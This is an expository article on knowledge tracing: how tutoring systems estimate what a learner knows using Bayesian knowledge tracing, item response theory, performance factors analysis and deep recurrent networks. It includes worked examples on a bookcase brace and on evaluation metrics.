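# Estimating What a User Already Knows: Knowledge Tracing, Bayesian Theory of Mind and Belief Tracking by Language Models

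## What is being estimated, and how an estimate is checked

Knowledge-state estimation is the task of working out a person's *knowledge state*, which is what they know about a subject, what they don't know, and what they believe about it that is false. Teachers estimate it whenever they decide whether to go over something again. Intelligent tutoring systems, programs that set exercises and choose hints for one learner at a time, calculate it. They keep a running estimate, called the *student model*, and use it to pick the next exercise. The model is usually split into skills small enough to track separately, such as adding fractions. Doctors, salespeople and AI assistants face the same task with less evidence, because few people take a test before asking them a question.

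### Four cases that call for different help

Someone building a bookcase wants a diagonal brace across the back of a frame 3 feet wide and 4 feet high. By Pythagoras' theorem, the brace has to be 5 feet long, because 3² + 4² = 5².

A builder who knows the theorem and uses it needs no help, and explaining it would only waste her time. A builder who has never learned the theorem has no belief about the length. This is ignorance, and telling him the rule, or just the number, is enough to correct it.

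A builder with a *false belief* is harder to help. Suppose he is sure that the diagonal equals the two sides added together, 7 feet. He won't ask for the length because he thinks he knows it, and if someone tells him "5 feet", he may well assume they misspoke. He needs a reason to give up his rule: 7 feet is the distance around the corner, and a straight line across has to be shorter.

The last builder could recite the theorem in an exam, but she fits a plank by marking it, trimming it and trying again because she doesn't notice that the frame contains a right triangle. LibreTexts' *Inert Knowledge*, a textbook page, describes people in much the same position building a doghouse and a bookcase. Its title is the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's term for knowledge that a person has but does not think of when it applies. Repeating the theorem to her does not help, but a cue such as "isn't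 that a right triangle?" does. UMPI's *Don't Just Learn It, Apply It*, a short teaching guide, draws the same lesson from classic work on analogies, in which people often failed to apply a known solution to a new problem until somebody prompted them to see the connection.

Researchers outside education also distinguish ignorance from false belief. *Developing Measures of Watershed Knowledge* separates absent knowledge from incorrect knowledge because the two may need different interventions. Schulz and Nakamoto (2025), in *Understanding health knowledge failures*, make the same distinction for health knowledge, using the terms "uninformed" and "misinformed". Measuring the distinction is harder. Lindgren, Damstra and colleagues, reviewing survey research on political knowledge, report broad agreement on the concept, but also cases where researchers used the same measure to identify the uninformed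 in one study and the misinformed in another.

### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe knowledge directly. According to the National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), an assessor sees what people say, do or make in a handful of situations and infers from this what they know, usually with more than one explanation still possible. The evidence comes in four kinds, each ambiguous in a different way.

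- Answers to questions: a right answer may be a lucky guess, and a wrong one may be a slip by someone who knows better.
- Actions: what people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe, so a builder who cuts a 7-foot plank may have the wrong rule or may simply like to leave a lot of spare wood.
- The steps of a solution: a wrong line may come from a wrong rule that the person applies every time, or from a single lapse of attention.
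- Ordinary talk: people mention only a small part of what they know, and they can repeat a technical word without understanding it.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh competing explanations of evidence. It starts from a *prior*, the probability of each explanation before the evidence comes in, and yields a *posterior*, the probability afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 builders choose the length of the brace from four options: 4, 5, 6 or 7 feet. Of these builders, 500 know the theorem, 300 have no view and 200 add the sides. Those who know the theorem pick 5 feet 94 percent of the time and each of the other options 2 percent of the time. Those with no view pick at random. Those who add the sides pick 7 feet 91 percent of the time and each of the other options 3 percent of the time. The resulting counts are as follows.

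| Answer | Know the theorem | No view | Add the sides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 feet | 10 | 75 | 6 | 91 |
| 5 feet (right) | 470 | 75 | 6 | 551 |
| 6 feet | 10 | 75 | 6 | 91 |
| 7 feet | 10 | 75 | 182 | 267 |

Now one of them, about whom nothing else is known, picks 7 feet. So did 267 builders, and 182 of those add the sides, which makes the probability that this one does 182/267, or 68 percent. Before the answer it was 20 percent. Written as a formula, for a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*:

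$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(E \mid H')\,P(H')} = \frac{0.91 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.91 \times 0.2} \approx 0.68$$

The numerator is how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, multiplied by how plausible the hypothesis was before the evidence. The denominator adds up this product for every hypothesis, so that the posteriors sum to one.

If the builder had picked 6 feet, the most likely explanation, at 82 percent (75 of 91), would have been that the builder had no view. That answer and the one the builder gave are both wrong, but they call for different help. A program that stores only "right" or "wrong" loses this distinction. Among all 449 wrong answers, 50 percent come from people with no view and 43 percent from people who add the sides, so the two explanations are almost equally likely. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra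 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutoring by language models, notes this gap, that a mastery estimate gives no information about misconceptions.

In the example, the *slip* rate, which is how often people who know the theorem still answer wrongly, is 6 percent, and the *guess* rate, which is how often people with no view answer correctly, is 25 percent.

The same table also shows two limits of the rule. It can only divide probability among the hypotheses on the list. Someone who believes that a diagonal is as long as the longer side will pick 4 feet, and the calculation will then give an 82 percent probability that he has no view. The builder who knows the theorem but never thinks of it at the workbench will pick 5 feet, like everyone else who knows it, so more questions of this sort won't identify her, though watching her work might.

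### Scoring an estimate

Researchers can't observe a learner's true knowledge state, so they mostly check a student model indirectly. *UIILD* (2022), which presents a diagnosis system for tutoring programs, describes the usual method, in which the model predicts the probability that the learner will answer a question correctly and the researcher compares this prediction with the learner's actual answer. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can give different results about which model is better.

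The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of predictions that match the learner's actual answers when a prediction of 0.5 or more counts as "right" and anything lower as "wrong". How to interpret an accuracy score depends on how often learners answer correctly. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas, 2021) lists a much-used 2009 dataset from the online tutoring system ASSISTments, in which 214,000 of 326,000 answers, or 66 percent, are correct. A predictor that always says "right" therefore reaches 66 percent accuracy on this dataset, but it misses every wrong answer, and those are the answers a tutor most needs to foresee. This score is the *base-rate baseline*, the score of a predictor that ignores the individual and always gives the average. The baseline varies between datasets. In the ASSISTments records from 2017, only 37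 percent of answers are correct, so always saying "wrong" scores 63 percent. In records from an engineering course, 77 percent are correct, so a model with 66 percent accuracy does worse there than always saying "right".

An example with 1,000 answers, 660 of them correct, shows how the other measures behave. Four predictors estimate the probability that each answer is correct. The first gives every answer the average, 0.66. The second gives every answer 1.0. The third splits the answers into two groups of 500 and gives 0.56 to one and 0.76 to the other, which matches the share correct in each group (280 and 380 answers). The fourth divides the third's predictions by two.

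| Predictor | Accuracy | AUC | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.66 | 66% | 0.50 | 0.449 | 0.224 |
| Always 1.0 | 66% | 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 0.56 or 0.76 | 66% | 0.61 | 0.429 | 0.214 |
| 0.28 or 0.38 | 34% | 0.61 | 0.544 | 0.326 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the top three rows. The two-level predictor has learned something about the answers, but both of its values are above 0.5, so it predicts "right" every time, as the baseline does. Matching the baseline's accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model works, though it does not prove that the model has learned nothing.

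*AUC* is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers that the model predicts to be correct against the share of wrong answers that it predicts to be correct, at every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example contains 660 × 340 = 224,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The two-level predictor puts 83,600 of them in the right order and ties on 107,200, so its AUC is (83,600 + 53,600) / 224,400, or 0.61. A predictor that treats everyone alike ties on every pair and gets 0.5, while one that orders every pair correctly gets 1.

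AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it is the same in the last two rows of the table. Pelánek (2015) uses the same operation in *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models* to show that dividing all predictions by two leaves AUC unchanged. Yet the halved predictions are badly wrong, since learners given a 28 percent chance of success succeed 56 percent of the time. They lack *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To check calibration, a researcher sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of correct answers.

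Poor calibration matters as soon as a program acts on the estimates. Tutoring systems typically treat a skill as mastered once its estimated probability reaches 95 percent, as Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas note. If estimates are half what they should be, no learner reaches that threshold, and learners keep practising what they can already do. Estimates that are too high make learners move on too early. A good model must also spread its predictions away from the average, because a model that always predicts an average of 0.66 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell learners apart.

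*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the prediction and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It sounds harmless, but in the table it gives the best score to the predictor that is certain of everybody. The reason takes one line of algebra. If a learner succeeds with true probability *q* and the model predicts *p*, the expected error is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q),$$

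which, for any *q* above one half, keeps falling as *p* rises, all the way to 1. Pelánek's own example is a student who gets 70 percent of answers right: predicting 0.7 gives an error of 0.42, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.34, although 0.7 is the truth. Squaring the distances before averaging removes the fault. Expected squared error is lowest exactly at *p* = *q*, and in Pelánek's example the honest prediction wins, 0.21 to 0.25. Many papers report the square root of this figure, the RMSE, which ranks models in the same order.

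Pelánek concludes that researchers should drop mean absolute error for this purpose and should not rely on AUC alone. Researchers have been slow to follow the advice on AUC. *MBP-KT* (2026), which presents a model for predicting learners' answers, still uses AUC as its primary measure, citing its robustness when correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. If a model's predictions are too low, applying the same correction to all of them can often fix the problem, but this doesn't change AUC. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports that raising AUC requires separate corrections for each question.

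That result suggests a problem with the worked example, which didn't specify what the two halves were. They could be weaker and stronger learners, but they could also be harder and easier questions, and then an AUC of 0.61 would reflect no knowledge of any person. Pelánek warns of this effect in data that mix very different items or students. A fairer baseline for a student model is therefore the average for each question, and a model has to beat that before its score counts as evidence that it captures something about the learner.

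### What counts as the truth

All of these scores use the learner's next answer as the ground truth. That answer is a convenient proxy for the knowledge state, but other proxies measure different things.

A test given some time after practice measures how much the learner has retained. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "learning" for relatively permanent change and "performance" for what an observer can see during practice or just after it. Either can occur without the other. A passenger who rides the same bus to work every day learns the route without showing it until the day she has to drive, while a learner who does well in a long block of identical exercises may remember little of it a few weeks later. Whether an estimate should predict learning or performance depends on its use. A tutor choosing the next hint needs to know what the learner can do now,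 but a tutor deciding whether a topic is finished needs to know what the learner will retain.

A quiz measures what someone can retrieve today, on the few points it covers. The National Research Council points out that the score also varies with the format of the questions, the timing and the person's health that day. A self-rating measures how confident people are by a standard each of them chooses privately, and *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) found it a misleading guide to how well people did. Success at a real task comes closest to what most helpers care about, but it also depends on luck and the quality of the tools. The builder who recites the theorem and then trims her plank by trial and error passes the quiz and fails the task, and both results are correct because they measure different things.

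Tutoring systems also complicate testing because the model being tested affects which data are collected. Pelánek imagines a system that wrongly treats two skills as one. Learners who do well on the first skill get credit for both, so the system stops giving them questions on the second. The records therefore contain hardly any of the answers that would expose the error.

False beliefs are the hardest part of the knowledge state to confirm. A wrong answer may come from a firm belief or a guess, and asking people how sure they are does not settle which. Graham's *Measuring Misperceptions?* reports that even survey respondents who say they are 100 percent certain of a falsehood often answer differently when asked again later.

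## Bayesian knowledge tracing: updating an estimate after each answer

*Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT) estimates what a learner knows from a series of answers, allowing for learning between them. After each answer, a program updates the estimate using Bayes' rule, then raises it slightly to account for what the learner may have picked up from the question. Corbett and Anderson (1994) described the method in *Knowledge tracing* for a tutor that taught programming, but did not tie it to a statistical framework. According to Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, it got its present name later because its formulas agree with Bayes' rule. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, still call it the most widespread way to model student learning.

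### Two states and four parameters

BKT treats every skill separately and assumes that a learner either knows it or doesn't. Nobody can observe this state directly, so BKT infers it from the learner's answers. This makes BKT a *hidden Markov model*, a model of something that moves between unobserved states. The chance of each move depends only on the current state, and each state produces observable signals with fixed probabilities. BKT describes each skill with four numbers.

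- Initial knowledge, *L*₀: the probability that a learner knows the skill before the first question.
- Learning, *T*: the probability that a learner who doesn't know the skill will know it after one more question and its feedback.
- Slip, *S*: the probability of a wrong answer from someone who knows the skill.
- Guess, *G*: the probability of a right answer from someone who doesn't.

In the standard version nobody forgets, so the only possible move is from not knowing to knowing.

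The program keeps one number per learner and skill, the probability *p* that the learner knows it. This is a probability and not an amount. An estimate of 0.75 means that three in four learners with this record know the skill, not that this learner knows three quarters of it. After a right answer, Bayes' rule changes *p* to

$$p' = \frac{p(1-S)}{p(1-S) + (1-p)G}$$

and after a wrong answer to

$$p' = \frac{pS}{pS + (1-p)(1-G)}.$$

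The learning step then moves a share *T* of the remaining doubt over to knowledge:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')\,T.$$

The chance that the next answer is right follows from the new estimate. Either the learner knows the skill and doesn't slip, or she doesn't know it and guesses well:

$$P(\text{right}) = p_{\text{next}}(1-S) + (1-p_{\text{next}})\,G.$$

For a skill with initial knowledge 0.4, learning 0.1, slip 0.1 and guess 0.2, the first formula raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75 after a right first answer. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, bringing the estimate to 0.775. The chance of a right answer to the next question is then 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.2 = 0.7425. In this example, the learner gets that question wrong and then answers three questions correctly.

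| Answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After the learning step | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| Wrong | 0.775 | 0.301 | 0.371 | 0.460 |
| Right | 0.371 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.728 |
| Right | 0.754 | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.857 |
| Right | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.891 |

The wrong answer more than cancels the right one. Someone who knows this skill answers wrong only one time in ten, and someone who doesn't answers wrong eight times in ten, so a wrong answer is eight times as likely from someone who doesn't know the skill. A right answer is only four and a half times as likely from someone who does, because people who don't know the skill guess correctly fairly often.

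### When practice stops

With the usual mastery threshold of 0.95, this learner stops after the fifth question. A learner who makes no errors stops after the third, because two right answers bring the estimate only to 0.945.

ASSISTments popularised a simpler rule, under which practice ends after three right answers in a row. The two rules agree here for a learner who makes no errors, but they differ when a learner gets two questions right and then one wrong. The simpler rule then requires three more right answers, while BKT requires only two because the earlier right answers still count.

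The number of questions depends heavily on the guess rate. With the other three parameters unchanged, a program with a guess rate of 0.05 stops after two straight right answers, one with 0.2 stops after three, and one with 0.5 stops after five. If the true rate is 0.2 and the program uses 0.5, learners who make no errors answer two more questions than they need (over-practice). The reverse mistake is worse for the learner. Suppose the questions are true-or-false, so the true guess rate is 0.5, but the program uses 0.2. It stops after three right answers with an estimate of 0.99, when the correct figure is 0.86. About one in seven of the learners it passes this way doesn't know the skill.

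A wrong slip rate matters mostly after an error. If the program in the example used a slip rate of 0.3, the estimate after the right answer and the wrong one would be 0.55 instead of 0.37, and the learner would need two more right answers to reach mastery instead of three. Some learners would then stop too early if the true slip rate were 0.1. If the true rate is 0.3 and the program uses 0.1, learners who know the skill have to answer one unnecessary question after each slip.

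Developers often have to choose the parameters before they have any data. In *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, Zhang and MacLellan used hand-picked values of 0.1 for initial knowledge, 0.05 for learning, 0.05 for guess and 0.02 for slip. With these values, two right answers raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.98. They had 30 simulated students practise fraction arithmetic under different stopping rules. Students did between 16 and 24 problems of each type when they had to get three right in a row, but fewer than five under BKT with the hand-picked values. On one skill, BKT let students start finishing after their third opportunity to practise it, when the error rate was still 77 percent.

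Zhang and MacLellan found that a programming error also contributed to the early stopping. After each step, the code updated every skill belonging to a problem type, so a correct numerator also counted as evidence about the denominator. A summer school had used the same code for two years without anyone noticing the error. A program can output an estimate of 95 percent mastery even when its calculation is wrong, and only checking the estimate against later answers will reveal the error.

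### Fitting the parameters

Researchers can estimate the four parameters for each skill from earlier learners' records. The most direct way is *grid search*, which tries every combination of values and keeps the one that best predicts the recorded answers. Testing each parameter from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 means trying about 96 million combinations per skill, so grid search is slow unless the researcher uses coarser steps or narrows the range.

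*Expectation maximization* (EM) starts from a guess at the parameters and improves it in rounds. If researchers knew whether each learner had the skill at each question, they could find all four parameters by counting. For instance, the guess rate would be the share of right answers among those given without the skill. Since researchers can't observe whether a learner has the skill, the first half of each round calculates the probability that the learner had it at each question, using the current parameters and all of the learner's answers, including later ones.

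A later answer can change the estimate a great deal. In the worked example, the learner had a 0.75 probability of knowing the skill when she gave her first, right answer. Once her second answer turns out to be wrong, the probability that she knew the skill at the first question falls to 0.29, because the model has no forgetting and the error would have to be a slip. Her three right answers after that bring it back up to 0.74, because they make a slip more likely. The second half of the round therefore counts her first answer as 0.74 of a right answer with knowledge and 0.26 of a right answer without it. It does the same for every answer from every learner, and then works out the new guess rate as

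$$G_{\text{new}} = \frac{\text{sum of } P(\text{not known}) \text{ over the right answers}}{\text{sum of } P(\text{not known}) \text{ over all answers}}.$$

Similar counts give estimates of the other three parameters, and the next round starts from the new values. No round makes the recorded answers less probable under the model. However, the procedure can stop at a local maximum, where the values fit the answers better than any nearby values but not as well as some others farther away, so researchers usually run it from several starting points.

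A much cruder method than EM predicts answers about as well. In *Learning Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Parameters with a Knowledge Heuristic and Empirical Probabilities*, Hawkins, Heffernan and Baker (2014) tried every point at which each learner could have acquired the skill and kept the one that best matched the learner's answers, averaging any ties. They then estimated the parameters by counting. On 61,522 ASSISTments problems from 1,579 students, EM had a slightly lower root mean squared error (0.424 against 0.428), but the cruder method scored slightly higher on a measure equivalent to AUC (0.61 against 0.59).

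The number of learners needed to estimate the parameters depends on the precision required. Badrinath and colleagues simulated answers from known parameters and refitted them. With ten answers per learner, the errors in learning and slip levelled off at about 50 learners, and those in guess and initial knowledge after 100. Adding learners helped much more than adding questions per learner. But the number of questions does matter for judging an individual's mastery. In the least favourable case they simulated, accuracy levelled off at about 15 answers per skill.

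The error can still be large after it levels off. Derrick Coetzee, in a paper for the 2014 workshop *Approaching Twenty Years of Knowledge Tracing*, found that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of learners, so halving it takes four times as many. He concluded that estimating the learning rate to even one reliable digit takes 1,000 learners or more. That figure is too high for ordinary skills, because it comes from a simulation with a guess rate of 0.5 and a slip rate of 0.67, in which learners who know the skill do worse than those who don't. With more plausible values, 1,000 learners with five answers each gave estimates mostly between 0.18 and 0.22 for a true learning rate of 0.2. By the square-root rule, 50 learners would give estimates mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3. This is precise enough to distinguish a skill that people learn quickly from one that they hardly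 learn at all, but not to compare two similar lessons.

### Different parameters, same predictions

Beck and Chang (2007) raised a more basic objection in *Identifiability*, arguing that even unlimited data might not determine the parameters. They gave three sets of values, all with learning 0.1 and slip 0.05, that predict the same average performance at every question. The last two columns below show what each set implies for a learner's second answer.

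| Set | Initial knowledge | Guess | Second answer right, all learners | Second answer right, if the first was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Knowledge" | 0.56 | 0.00 | 57% | 95% |
| "Guess" | 0.36 | 0.30 | 58% | 74% |
| "Reading Tutor" | 0.01 | 0.53 | 58% | 58% |

In the first set, more than half of learners know the skill at the start and nobody guesses. In the last, almost nobody knows it at the start and more than half of guesses succeed. Both sets would produce the same chart of average performance, but by Beck and Chang's count, the first implies 24 practice opportunities before mastery and the last implies 32.

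van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed where the ambiguity comes from. Averaged over all learners, the chance of a right answer after *j* earlier questions is

$$P(\text{right}) = 1 - S - (1-S-G)(1-L_0)(1-T)^j.$$

Guess and initial knowledge appear only in the product (1 − *S* − *G*)(1 − *L*₀), which is about 0.42 for all three sets. A higher guess rate with lower initial knowledge can therefore give the same curve. Fitting BKT to average performance yields only three quantities, which are too few to determine its four parameters.

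Individual sequences of answers contain more information than the averages, as the last column of the table shows. If nobody guesses, a learner who gets the first question right knows the skill and will almost certainly get the second one right too. If nearly everybody is guessing, the first answer is almost no help in predicting the second. The three sets can therefore be distinguished using each learner's answers. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) make this argument in their reply, *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*. They use an existing result about hidden Markov models to show that, under mild conditions, only one set of parameters fits the full distribution of answers. Van de Sande reached the same conclusion and recommended fitting to individual sequences, which is what EM does.

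The reply is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't remove the practical problem Beck and Chang had found. Their data came from 360 children using a reading tutor that scored them by speech recognition, with each of 3,532 English words treated as a separate skill. They fitted the model using EM rather than fitting it to averages, and still got absurd results. Children would supposedly need 302 practice opportunities to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". For about a quarter of the words, the fitted learning rate was 0.002 or less.

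Beck and Chang addressed this by starting each parameter from a prior distribution, which acts like a few imaginary observations. For initial knowledge, they used the equivalent of nine learners who know the word and six who don't. A word with little data stays near this average, while a word with plenty of data can move away from it. The three estimates fell to 24, 16 and 15 opportunities. Prediction on new data hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.620 against 0.614 before, but the parameters gave a more believable account of what the children knew. Children should know common words better than rare ones, and word frequency now explained 16 percent of the variation in initial knowledge, up from 1 percent.

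### Parameters that contradict their meaning

A fitted model can also predict well with parameter values that make no sense given what they are supposed to represent. If the guess rate is 0.6 and the slip rate 0.5, the model predicts that people who don't know the skill will do better than people who do. From an estimate of 0.40, a right answer then lowers the estimate to 0.36 and a wrong one raises it to 0.45, before the model adjusts for learning. *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities* (Baker, Corbett and Aleven, 2008) drew attention to such *degenerate* models and required both rates to stay below 0.5. Many systems use tighter bounds, and Williams College's *Predicting What Students Know*, an interactive introduction to BKT, gives 0.3 for guess and 0.1 for slip as typical.

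Van de Sande showed that the reversal happens only when the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1. The usual bounds are therefore conventions that leave a safety margin, and they can be wrong for a particular system. For example, the reading tutor had a guess rate above 0.5 because its speech recogniser often accepted words that the child had misread.

Degenerate values have at least two causes, one of which is the starting point of the search. Shchepakin and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with sensible parameters, each with 300 learners answering ten questions, and standard EM gave degenerate values for 20 of them. They then took one data set that had given sensible values and fitted it from 100 random starting points. Twenty of those fits were degenerate, so the data were not the cause. Their version of EM, which searches only among permitted values, recovered sensible parameters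 in all of these cases.

One of their conditions is too strict, though. It requires every wrong answer to lower the estimate even after the learning step, which is only possible if initial knowledge exceeds

$$\frac{(1-G)\,T}{1-S-G}.$$

In the worked example this floor is 0.114. Badrinath and colleagues give common values for algebra skills: initial knowledge 0.08, learning 0.3, guess 0.15 and slip 0.05. The floor for these values is 0.32, so the condition rules them out. Yet these values are plausible. Under them, a learner who almost certainly didn't know the skill gets a question wrong, reads the feedback, and then has about a 30 percent chance of knowing it.

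The other cause is that people may not learn the way the model describes. Doroudi and Brunskill generated answers from different models of learning, fitted BKT to them, and found that the best-fitting parameters could be degenerate. Bounding guess and slip keeps the numbers plausible, but it doesn't fix the mismatch and it hides the evidence that something is wrong. Shchepakin and colleagues suggest using this evidence to check the questions, since the wording may be at fault when learners who know a skill seem to do worse on a question than those who don't.

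### Variants and what they repair

Most variants let one of the four parameters differ between questions or learners, or add a fifth. Badrinath and colleagues collected several of them in pyBKT, a free Python library, and checked them against the results in the original papers.

Standard BKT gives every question on a skill the same guess and slip rates, so a learner who happens to get hard questions looks less knowledgeable than one who gets easy ones. A variant, KT-IDEM, fits separate rates for each question, which requires many answers per question. On the ten ASSISTments skills with the most data, where each question template had roughly 1,000 answers, it raised AUC by an average of 0.019. Part of any such gain comes from modeling the questions better rather than the learner, but the estimate of the learner also improves when a wrong answer to a hard question counts against her less than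 a wrong answer to an easy one.

Standard BKT also gives all learners the same initial knowledge and learning rate. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, warn that such wrong assumptions can be unfair. In their simulations, as Zhang and MacLellan summarise them, weaker students could finish with lower test scores even when the model predicted that almost everyone had mastered the skill. One fix sets a starting estimate of 0.90 for learners who get the first question right and 0.15 for the rest. It predicted the final answers better than standard BKT on 30 of 42 problem sets in its original test and on 27 of 42 in the pyBKT replication. A related version starts from each student's average on earlier problem sets. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania list it as much better on one set of ASSISTments data and on a genetics tutor, but much worse on another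 set from ASSISTments. Badrinath and colleagues cite work in which an individual learning rate improved prediction more than individual initial knowledge did.

Forgetting takes a fifth parameter, *F*, the probability that someone who knows the skill no longer knows it at the next question. The learning step becomes

$$p_{\text{next}} = p'(1-F) + (1-p')\,T.$$

With *F* at 0.05, the first right answer in the worked example brings the estimate to 0.7375 instead of 0.775. Adding forgetting raised pyBKT's AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on ASSISTments data from 2009–2010, and was enough to match a neural network model on several data sets.

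*Item response theory* (IRT), the standard statistical model behind many large tests, deals with learners and questions together. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer depends on the difference between a person's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

In basic item response theory (IRT), the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent when the learner's ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. Basic IRT treats ability as fixed, so it suits a single exam better than weeks of practice. Combined models keep BKT's two states and learning step but make the guess and slip probabilities depend on ability and difficulty. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* (Khajah) presents one that gives each learner several abilities. It updates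 them as answers come in, so it also works for people who were not in the original data. A second model learns from the answers which questions belong to which skill, a grouping experts otherwise have to make by hand. On seven of eight real data sets, these extensions came within 0.04 AUC of the best models available.

The combination also partly addresses BKT's separate treatment of each skill. In the standard version, ten right answers on adding fractions leave the estimate for subtracting them unchanged. *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* left BKT out of its comparison because BKT could not use answers on one skill to predict another without a more elaborate design. Including an overall ability lets answers on one skill somewhat affect the estimates for others, and neural knowledge tracing goes further by learning the connections between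 skills from large answer logs.

### No place for a false belief

All of these variants keep the same two states: a learner either knows the skill or doesn't. The second state includes both people who have no view and people who are sure of something false. In the bookcase example, BKT lowers the estimate by the same amount whether a builder answers 6 feet or 7 feet, and gives both builders the same chance of learning from the next question.

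A *mal-rule*, a wrong rule that a learner applies consistently, can look like partial mastery. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 58 − 23 right and 53 − 28 wrong. On a mixture of such problems, BKT can only model the record as some combination of guesses, slips and learning, so the estimate goes up and down with the order of the questions even though the child's method never changes. Her answer to 53 − 28 is 35, which indicates the rule she is using, but standard BKT records it only as "wrong".

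## Learning the knowledge state from large answer logs

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) models each skill separately, using four parameters to infer knowledge from answers. Researchers have since used the millions of answers recorded by online learning platforms to build models that assume less about how people learn. Some of these models add up a few counts taken from a learner's past answers. Others are neural networks, programs that use thousands of adjustable weights to form their own summary of all of a learner's answers.

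### Logistic models

Item response theory (IRT) predicts the chance of a right answer from the learner's ability, *θ*, minus the question's difficulty, *b*. That chance is σ(*θ* − *b*), where the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable.

Basic IRT leaves out practice. *Performance factors analysis* (PFA) puts it in by counting, for each skill *k* that a question needs, how many earlier questions the learner got right (*c*) and wrong (*f*):

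$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k}\big(\beta_k + \gamma_k\, c_{s,k} + \rho_k\, f_{s,k}\big)\Big)$$

The weight *β* is how easy the skill is, and *γ* and *ρ* are the amounts added for each earlier success and failure. If these are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, a learner with no practice has a 38 percent chance of a right answer, and one with four successes and two failures has a 71 percent chance. *ρ* may be positive, because people learn from feedback on their mistakes, or negative, because mistakes suggest that the learner is struggling. PFA ignores the order of the answers, so the second learner's chance is 71 percent whether the two failures came first or last.

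Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, combined IRT and PFA into a stronger logistic model. It uses IRT's ability and difficulty, PFA's counts for each skill, and total counts of the learner's right and wrong answers across all skills. It replaces each count *n* with log(1 + *n*), so a learner's first success changes the sum about fourteen times as much as the twentieth. Adding the total counts improved prediction on every data set they tried.

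### Deep knowledge tracing

In *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015) trained a recurrent neural network to summarize a student's past answers. This kind of network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each item to the next.

The input is the learner's latest answer. If the data contain 124 kinds of exercise, the program writes the answer as a list of 248 numbers, all of them 0 except for a single 1. The position of the 1 gives both the exercise and the result, for instance "adding fractions, right". The network combines this list, *x*, with its previous *hidden state*, *h*, which in their experiments was a list of 200 numbers:

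$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}\,x_t + W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

The matrix *W*ₕₓ determines how the new answer changes the state, and *W*ₕₕ determines how much of the old state carries over and in what form. The function tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. From the new hidden state, the network computes its output, a probability of success for every exercise in the data:

$$y_t = \sigma(W_{yh}\,h_t + b_y)$$

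Training scores only the network's prediction for the exercise the learner attempted next. If the network predicted an 80 percent chance of a correct answer, the penalty is −log 0.8, or 0.22, when the learner answered correctly and −log 0.2, or 1.61, when the learner answered incorrectly. The training program adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole log. Piech and colleagues got their best results with a variant called LSTM (long short-term memory), in which each hidden number keeps its value until a learned gate clears it.

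Each answer updates every probability, so success on one skill can raise the estimate for another. Piech and colleagues plot the predictions for one pupil over 50 exercises on Khan Academy, a free learning site. She seems to master finding where a line crosses each axis, then has trouble graphing linear equations.

The 200 hidden numbers have no labels. With 50 skills, the network has roughly 250,000 weights, compared with BKT's 200 parameters, and none of those weights can be read as a mastery estimate. Vie and Kashima (2023) offer a partial interpretation in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*. For a single exercise, the output formula is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus a constant, passed through σ. This is IRT with many abilities instead of one, where the abilities change after each answer and the constant represents the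 exercise's easiness. They also found that a simpler output step, possibly with fewer weights, could predict better.

However, the hidden state may contain more than knowledge, because nothing in the training restricts it to that. It may include anything that helps predict the next answer, such as whether the learner is distracted today or which questions usually follow each other.

### Attention instead of a running summary

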